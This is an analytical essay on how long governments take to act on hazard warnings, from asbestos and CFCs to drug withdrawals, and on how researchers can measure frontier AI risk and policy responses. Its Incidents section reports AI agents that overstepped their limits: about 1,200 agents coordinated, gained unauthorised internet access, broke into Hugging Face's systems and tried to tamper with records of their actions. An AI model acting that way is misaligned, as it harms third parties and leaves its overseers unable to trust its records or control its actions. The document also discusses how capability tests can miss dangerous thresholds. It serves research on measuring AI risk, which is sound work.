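If each warning about asbestos is paired with a measure that fits it, the British government took 33 years to act on dust and 39 years to act on mesothelioma. The 33-year figure understates the delay, because the rules of 1931 were mostly not put into practice. A critic of the government would quote the 101 years from Deane's report to the ban, but this compares a warning about one hazard with the remedy for another. Deane warned about lung damage from dust, for which the obvious remedy was ventilation, and doctors did not report cancers among asbestos workers until the 1930s. A defender would quote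 one year, but this counts only from when the government had finished its own study.

Historians can also disagree about which warnings count as "credible." Deane was not a doctor, but she had medical evidence and explained which mortality statistics would settle the question. A historian who accepts weaker evidence will date the first warning earlier and measure a longer lag for the same government response.

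Governments were slow to act on asbestos partly because the diseases it causes take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories usually became less dusty in that time. Whenever evidence of harm emerged, officials could say that it reflected old conditions and that current ones were safe, and nobody could prove them wrong for another generation. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

They also report an estimate of the harm the delay caused. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands calculated that a ban in 1965, once experts had widely accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. This estimate is closer to Maor's benchmark than a count of years is, although a campaigning organisation commissioned it. A full account would also include the lives that asbestos saved through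 fire insulation and brake linings, and consider whether substitutes could have saved them too.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers have long given livestock small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In a 1969 report, the Swann Committee, a group of experts advising the British government, warned that this could breed resistant bacteria that endangered people. (*Twelve late lessons* dates the committee to 1967.) In 1971 Britain stopped farmers from using penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters without a prescription. The European Union banned four more antibiotics for this purpose in 1999 and the rest from 2006.

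The lag is therefore two years to the first restriction and 37 years to the last. The first restriction was a real measure, but other antibiotics stayed in use, and according to the European Environment Agency the committee's concerns about resistance were not pursued until the 1990s. The antimicrobials case study attributes the delay to a narrow focus on what scientists knew precisely and neglect of what they did not know.

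British officials made a similar mistake over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in cattle in 1986. Research on whether cows passed it to their calves did not start until 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch the related sheep disease scrapie began only in 1996. Throughout, the government cited a lack of evidence but had not tried to collect that evidence, so it could hardly defend the delay by pointing to the value of waiting for information.

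### Two faster responses

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* lists an American ban on CFCs in aerosols in 1978, a voluntary European Community limit on production in 1979, and a framework treaty in Vienna in 1985. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on production and consumption, followed in 1987.

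The lag was thus four years to the first national ban, 13 years to the binding treaty and about 20 years to the first sign of success, a decline in total chlorine in the lower atmosphere since 1994 (European Environment Agency, 2003). WMO, the United Nations weather agency, says that convincing evidence of ozone destruction came only in the mid-1980s, when scientists observed a dramatic springtime loss over Antarctica. Measured from then, the lag to the treaty was about two years.

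People disagree about what the CFC case shows. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), by the American environmental policy institute IGSD, presents the treaty as action taken while the consequences were still uncertain. Brooks's *New Statesman* article *Sherwood Rowland* (2012) stresses the 13 years between the warning and the treaty, and argues that governments needed a disaster before they would act. The dates partly support both views. The United States restricted aerosols long before anyone had seen the ozone hole, but governments agreed on the binding treaty two years after its discovery. At that point, scientists had not settled what was causing the hole, so the negotiators were still acting under uncertainty.

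Recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, drew a quicker response. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other American scientists published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments because the altered bacteria might be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, two years after the letter and 16 months after the meeting. But the guidelines were binding only on research that the NIH funded. Congress considered bills to cover private laboratories as well but passed none, so the delay has no end date if only legislation counts as action.

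The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA were largely the same people who would have to stop their experiments. The NIH also paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to its grants without a new law. There was very little of what punctuated equilibrium theory calls friction. A CFC treaty needed the consent of many countries, but the first bans covered aerosols, and manufacturers could replace the gas in most spray cans fairly cheaply. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the replacements too.

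However, cheap substitutes do not guarantee that governments will act quickly. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s there were alternatives for most uses of asbestos. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos cartels worked to keep these alternatives from spreading. Asbestos producers had more to lose from substitutes than a chemical company that could make its own. The evidence also differed. Scientists could measure the ozone hole every spring, while each asbestos cancer reflected exposure decades earlier. These explanations are plausible, but the four cases differ in too many ways to show which mattered most.

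The harm done by a lag depends on how fast the hazard grows. A hazard that doubles in severity every 20 years grows 1.6-fold during a 13-year lag, while one that doubles every year quadruples in two years. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* reports that yearly releases of the two main CFCs grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes in the early 1970s. Much of that growth had therefore already happened when Molina and Rowland published their paper. Some of these gases last for more than a century, so even a prompt ban could not have removed what was already in the air.

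### Were the false alarms few?

Every case in the first EEA volume concerned a hazard that turned out to be real. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but found no suitable ones. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* compiled 88 alleged examples from a literature search and expert interviews. Most came from a handful of works, several of them critical of environmental and health regulation.

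To count as a false alarm under their definition, a case had to meet two conditions. Authorities must have suspected a risk and imposed measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and then on the scientific literature. A count of their list gives these totals:

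| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the warning labels on saccharin, a mass vaccination against swine flu, a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease again ruined the harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of a false alarm should not stop governments from acting.

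In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) criticized how risks were classified in an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. He said they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. They also counted one risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product. He wrote that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might reach a slightly different count, but they maintain that genuine false alarms are few.

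The 32 unresolved cases matter more than disputes over individual labels, because it is much harder to show that something is safe than that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A mistaken alarm can therefore stay in the uncertain category for decades. Among the 64 cases classed as real, uncertain or false, the share of false alarms is 6% if every uncertain risk proves real and 56% if none does. (The upper figure is too high to the extent that governments never regulated some of the uncertain risks.)

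To judge governments fairly, a study of how they treat warnings has to include warnings that never led to regulation, because governments were right to disregard some of them. A study of excessive regulation can reasonably leave these out. In 1998, for example, a small study suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies rightly kept recommending the vaccine throughout.

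The comparison with ignored warnings is also weaker than it looks. Critics of regulation supplied most of the alleged false alarms, and editors looking for lessons about precaution supplied the ignored warnings. Comparing the rates of false alarms and ignored warnings would require drawing both from the same set of warnings.

The 1976 swine flu response shows that a short lag is not always good. In late January 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and on 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The lag was two months, shorter than in any case above. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic followed. By mid-December the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal, and the disorder was more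 common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew at the time, and they are right to guard against hindsight bias. But one adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the government's disease control centre thought distributing it would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

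### The time to withdraw 462 medicines

Medicines offer a much larger sample. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of suspected harm, found by searching regulators' records, World Health Organization lists and medical literature. It lists, for each medicine, the year of launch, the year of the first published report of the harm, and the year of the first withdrawal in any country.

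| Median interval in years (middle half of cases) | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

These lags are far shorter than those for asbestos, perhaps because regulators already had the power to withdraw a medicine, and doctors could often switch patients to another. But a quarter of the medicines were not withdrawn anywhere until 15 years or more after the first report. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was no stronger than case reports, which describe individual patients and cannot by themselves show that the medicine caused the harm. A regulator who acted on every such report would remove some useful medicines.

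The lag from first report of harm to withdrawal seems to have halved for newer medicines, but some of this may be an artefact of when the search ended. It covered withdrawals only up to 2014, so it missed slower withdrawals of recent medicines. A medicine with a first report in 2005, for example, could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within nine years. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in this lag among medicines launched after 1960, although reports of harm came sooner than they used to.

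The figures also give the lag only for the country that acted first. Only 43 of the medicines left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country. Every other country that sold one of those 179 either had a longer lag than the one recorded or had decided that the benefits justified the risk.

The median of six years covers only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, so it does not show how long regulators typically take to respond to a warning. Onakpoya and colleagues cite figures showing that less than 2% of the new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. Many of the others must also have prompted reports of harm. Some of those reports were mistaken, others led to a warning label, and a few may have been sound warnings that regulators still have not heeded.

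### Warnings that leave no history

Gee and Greenberg recall that asbestos factories used to invite retired workers to an annual party, where current employees pointed to the healthy pensioners as proof that the dust was harmless. The workers who could have proved otherwise were too ill to attend or had died. Collections of ignored warnings are biased in the opposite direction, because historians rarely write about warnings that proved wrong or that governments acted on early enough to prevent any harm.

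Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings about new chemicals, of which 40 are correct:

| | Government acts within two years | Government does not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning correct | 20 (harm averted) | 20 (disaster) |
| Warning wrong | 10 (needless rules) | 50 (no harm) |

This government acted promptly on half of the correct warnings and on only a sixth of the wrong ones. Someone who studies only the disasters will find 20 correct warnings, all acted on late, and may conclude that governments always wait too long. The record of those 20 disasters would be the same if the government had averted 200 others, or none. It can show how a government comes to act late on a correct warning, but not how often that happens. People who cite these histories to predict how governments will treat AI need to know that frequency.

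The second EEA volume partly corrects for this by including five stories that illustrate the benefits of responding quickly, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. But the editors still chose the stories, and a successful precaution is hard to recognise. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1978, after the feared harm did not appear. The early rules may have prevented an accident, or there may never have been much danger. The restrictions on CFCs are easier to judge because scientists could keep measuring chlorine and ozone after the treaty.

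### Following every warning forward

To find out how long governments usually take, a researcher would have to choose the warnings before knowing how they turned out. The sample might be every safety alert that a named set of scientific bodies issued about a certain class of product between two dates. The researcher would decide in advance what counts as an effective measure, then follow every alert, including those that nobody remembers.

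At the end of the study, some alerts will still have had no response. Leaving them out makes governments look too fast, because the slowest responses are the ones most likely to be missing. Treating them as if the government had responded on the last day has a similar effect. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the true lag is known only to be longer than the time observed. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of warnings still without a response after *t* years:

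S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each time up to *t* when a government responded. In each bracket, *d* is the number of warnings that received a response at that time, and *n* is the number still under observation and without a response just before it.

Suppose governments responded to five of ten warnings, after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 years. The other five had received no response when observation ended, which was after 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 years because scientists had issued them at different dates. Counting all ten warnings, the estimated share without a response is 90% after one year, 80% after two and 70% after three. Observation of one warning ends at four years, leaving six, so the response at five years lowers the share by a sixth, to 58%. Observation of two more ends at six and seven years, leaving three, so the response at eight years lowers the share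 by a third, to 39%. The estimated median lag is eight years, when the share first falls below half, compared with three years if only the completed lags are counted.

The method assumes that, after observation of a warning ends, governments are as likely to act on it as on warnings still under observation. That is reasonable if the study ran out of time, but not if scientists have since shown that the warning was wrong. A government has no reason to act on a refuted warning, so the researcher should record refutation as a separate outcome. The researcher could then report how often governments acted on warnings before scientists confirmed or refuted them, and how many of those warnings turned out to be right.

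Measuring how long governments took to act on warnings is most feasible for medicines, because regulators log reports of suspected side effects as they arrive. For other technologies, a researcher would probably have to reconstruct the warnings from old journals and newspapers. Warnings that came true are the easiest to find, because later writers cite them.

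## How can the severity of warnings about frontier AI be measured?

Nobody can yet say which warnings about frontier AI were right, so researchers studying whether governments are keeping up have to estimate the severity of the risk while it is still developing. There is no widely accepted measure of severity, so they use substitutes: tests of what AI models can do, developers' statements that a model has become dangerous, incident records, and expert opinion.

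### Tests of capability

The best-known tests come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may take a different amount of time.

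In its original data, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that, by November 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same reporting, the horizon was by then doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

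The longest horizons are also the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was succeeding at most of METR's tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), can measure longer horizons because it includes much longer tasks, but many of the human times are again estimates. According to the second half of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

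Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR's own update reported that its staff judged none of the results useful when it asked models to design new tests of AI (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Figures from inside the companies are far below the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, not a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own. He calculates that benchmark trends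 imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap may come from how tasks are timed, since an expert in a particular field can finish a task up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Still, OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, and this trend supports a more optimistic view of AI progress than the current level does.

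Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its top score rose steadily by about 14 points a year from late 2024, while on OpenAI's internal version it has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points more than GPT-6 Astra and above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this notable but stress that it is one data point. Epoch AI has found that the acceleration on its metrics is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

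A third measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI recently published perplexity figures for models that have had only their initial training. The blogger TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture.

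The table compares these growth rates. The second row uses a rule of thumb that Naam reports, in which five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 14 points a year, or about 9% |
| 80% time horizon, inferred from that index | About sevenfold a year |
| 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | About tenfold a year |
| OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks | Twofold in seven months |
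| OpenAI's perplexity measure, GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | Almost none in three years |

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement. Capability scores are therefore ordinal, like most policy scores. A government that doubled the staff of its AI testing agency every year would be far ahead of the first row and far behind the third.

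Even a perfect capability scale would not measure harm. For a crime such as hacking, the expected harm is roughly:

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Better models mainly raise the chance that an attack succeeds, and faster software repairs can lower it. The number of attempts depends on who can use the model. Hacking tests, which the UK AI Security Institute and others run, are more closely tied to a particular harm than a general index is, but they cover only part of the formula. In an offline experiment, Epoch's researchers found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though they could not repeat the result with Chrome. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best downloadable models are only six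 or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Yet Stewart (2026), in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, links to an Epoch data page labelled as showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Attackers may need time to adopt new tools, or defenders may be using the same models. Either way, a researcher who measured severity by capability would have found a sharp rise while recorded harm did not change.

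### Developers' danger thresholds

Several AI companies have published policies that define in advance how much capability is too dangerous and list the safeguards that should follow when a model crosses that threshold. A company's declaration that a model has crossed one looks like an ideal measure of severity, because it has a clear date and comes from the people who know the model best.

But a declaration can reflect a company's caution as well as its model's capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it had not established whether the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and could not rule it out. A less careful company with the same model and evidence might have declared nothing, so a rise in the number of declarations could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies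 have become more careful.

A dispute in late 2026 concerned a different threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had set it at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's capability index the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Cotra, who works at METR,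 that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

The evidence is less decisive than that. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, which includes speeds well below the line. The line also applies to acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure that is itself very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

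Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic also had conflicting incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, but crossing the threshold brings costly obligations. The threshold also has a drawback as a measure of severity. It refers to a rate of progress, and analysts can recognise a faster rate only after watching several models improve, so even an honest company will probably declare the crossing late.

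### How tests can miss a threshold

Testers may also be late to notice that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that AI systems move up it by one unit per time step. Testers have a set of tests, each aimed at some level of danger, and their estimate is the highest level that any test detects. In the model, tests can miss a capability but never report one that is absent, so the estimate is always a lower bound on the true level.

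The quality of testing at each level is a detection rate, *k*. If the rate is constant, the chance that testers have still not noticed that a system has crossed the threshold *y\** by the time its danger reaches *y* is:

P(not detected) = e^(−k(y − y\*))

Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. They then let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had paid for harder tests. Rates of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones reproduce their results:

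| Tests | Crossings never detected by level 10 | Average lag when detected, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost none | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then sparse | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then sparse | 41% | 1.27 |

The 41% comes from one unit of weak testing and four units of sparse testing, e^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = e^−0.9. If the threshold lies well into the sparse range, testers miss it more than 80% of the time, however good their easier tests are.

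In the two rows with weak tests, the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when testing gets worse, because the slowest detections become misses and are no longer counted in the average. Anyone who studied only the thresholds that testers eventually detected would think that testing had improved. Historians make the same mistake about governments when they leave out warnings that never received a response.

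These numbers are illustrative. Real dangers do not lie on one scale, and real tests can raise false alarms, which the model rules out. But the model illustrates two errors that affect any severity series built from tests. If tests are sparse at the top of the scale, measured severity levels off while real severity keeps rising, then jumps when someone introduces harder tests, even if no AI model has changed. And if testers detect a threshold crossing eight months late and a government acts three months after that, the government will appear to have taken three months to respond to a danger that had existed for eleven. Ordinary delays add to this lag. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, and that METR does not measure some models at all.

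Even after a detection, people may not believe the result. Bova and colleagues point out that a developer with a deadline may dismiss an early detection as a false positive and then put its effort into justifying the dismissal.

### Incidents

Incidents are closer to harm than test scores are, and some serious ones occurred in 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately instead coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised access to the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The Indian Express describes several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents that year.

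There is no obvious way to count such an event. A database with one entry per event would give it the same weight as a chatbot that misquoted an airline's refund policy. Counting agents would add over a thousand to the total, while counting victims might add one. The researcher has to weight each incident by its actual or potential damage, and estimating potential damage requires judging what could have happened.

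Incident counts also grow when people use AI more. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% from September to October 2026. If each dollar's worth of use carried the same risk, incidents would also rise by 62% in a month even though no model had become more dangerous. The researcher should divide incidents by use when judging whether the models themselves are getting more dangerous, but not when measuring severity for the public, because more incidents are worse for the public even if heavier use causes them.

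Greater disclosure, by contrast, raises the count of incidents without raising the harm. Many incidents happen inside companies, and outsiders learn of them only if the company or a victim discloses them. A law that requires reporting would probably produce a surge in recorded incidents in its first year, which a careless analyst could mistake for evidence that the law had failed. It is safest to compare periods with the same reporting rules.

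None of the worst harms from frontier AI has occurred so far. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10% in each of the past four years, the chance of getting through all four without one would still have been 66% (0.9⁴). Four years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider capability, safeguards and motives together, which no test can do, and they have expressed their views in many forms. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The number of signatures mostly measures agreement and publicity, and gives a minister little evidence of how likely the harm is. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments, gives a much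 fuller account of the research, including where experts disagree, but it doesn't reduce the evidence to a single probability that a researcher could plot over time.

Forecasts put numbers on when advanced AI might arrive, but they differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed and checked the work. Some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

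The two dates are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey and their definitions sound alike. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues note that a question's wording can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so only surveys with identical questions can show whether experts have become more worried. Even then, an arrival date does not measure severity, because someone may expect powerful AI next year and also expect it to be safe.

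Few forecasts have been resolved, so there is also little evidence of whose judgement to trust. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The figure reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Naam calculates that the scenario *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, overestimating the length of real research tasks that AI could handle by more than a hundredfold.

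Many of the experts who warn about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Critics suspect them of advertising their products' power or of seeking rules that would burden smaller rivals. But an employee who warns about a product may also be risking her career and her shares, so people cannot tell from an expert's stake in a company which way a warning is biased. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI themselves. They predicted that companies would otherwise fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests. Clark was at Anthropic. In 2026, much of the evidence about frontier AI still came from companies' internal data.

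### Coding a warning

Since no series measures severity directly, a researcher who wants to know whether warnings have escalated should record what each one claims. Five entries cover most of what matters:

- Source: who issued the warning, what evidence they could see, and what they stood to gain or lose.
- Specificity: whether the warning names a harm, a mechanism that would cause it, or both.
- Stated probability: a number, a verbal estimate such as "likely", or nothing.
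- Time frame: the date or period in which the harm or an earlier step towards it might occur.
- Independence: which people and data the warning shares with others in the sample.

The coder should work from the warning's text alone, without looking at how governments responded. A second coder should code the same text to check whether they agree. The table shows the code applied to three warnings. The first is a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

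| | Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 22 authors, some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Non-profit with 11 weeks of access to the company |
| Specificity | A harm but no mechanism | A mechanism and several harms | A measurement of one step in the mechanism |
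| Stated probability | None | No overall figure in the main argument | No headline figure for harm; a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times |
| Time frame | None | Months-long AI research projects automated by mid-2028, as a tentative extrapolation | No major bottlenecks seen for the next 12 months, with low confidence |
| Independence | Many people endorsing one sentence | Shares Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio with the 2023 statement; cites Anthropic's figures | New analysis, but of Anthropic's data |

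METR's entry needs a note on interests as well. Its money comes mainly from philanthropists, but it receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

The warnings become more specific. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, progress fades because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the automated workforce. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that after full automation such values would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else got in the way. They also list possible obstacles, including a shortage of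 computing power for experiments. Opponents can test claims like these, which they could not do with the 2023 statement.

But a more specific warning is not necessarily more severe. The 2023 statement already named extinction, so later writers could escalate only by saying that it had become more likely or nearer. Without probabilities, a coder cannot tell whether they thought it more likely. Their time frames suggest that they think the danger is close, but the 2023 statement gives no date for comparison. The survey of AI researchers from the same year is more useful because respondents gave probabilities. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Repeating that question every year would reveal escalation better than another open letter would.

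Some warnings are vague about the danger but precise about the remedy. In early December 2026, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and hacking. TheZvi's *AI #197* reports that the government and eight technology companies also urged a rapid change to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A code for warnings about such narrower risks might need a sixth entry, for the recommended action. The code would also show when a warning came from the government itself, which could not then easily claim to be unaware of the risk.

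The entry for independence affects how much weight a run of warnings deserves. If *n* warnings are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten warnings whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much evidence as 3.6 independent warnings, and at a correlation of 0.8 they provide about as much as 1.2. Nobody knows the correlation for warnings about AI, but the researcher can look for causes of error that the warnings share. For example, METR is separate from Chan and colleagues and uses different methods, but both groups' warnings could be wrong if Anthropic's records overstate how much work its AI does.

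## How can government responses to frontier AI be measured?

Governments publish and date much of what they do about AI, so their responses are easier to observe than the risks. A researcher can count bills, add up budgets, list officials' powers, record how often officials use them, or score the content of published documents. A government can do well on one measure and badly on another. The UK's AI Security Institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), but no British statute requires developers to let it test their models.

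### Counting laws and money

A count of AI bills can overstate how fast governments are responding to frontier AI, because the bills cover many different subjects. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Their subjects include deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems. Nearly all states have banned AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent, and over half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material. These may be good laws, but they don't address models that can break into a company's network.

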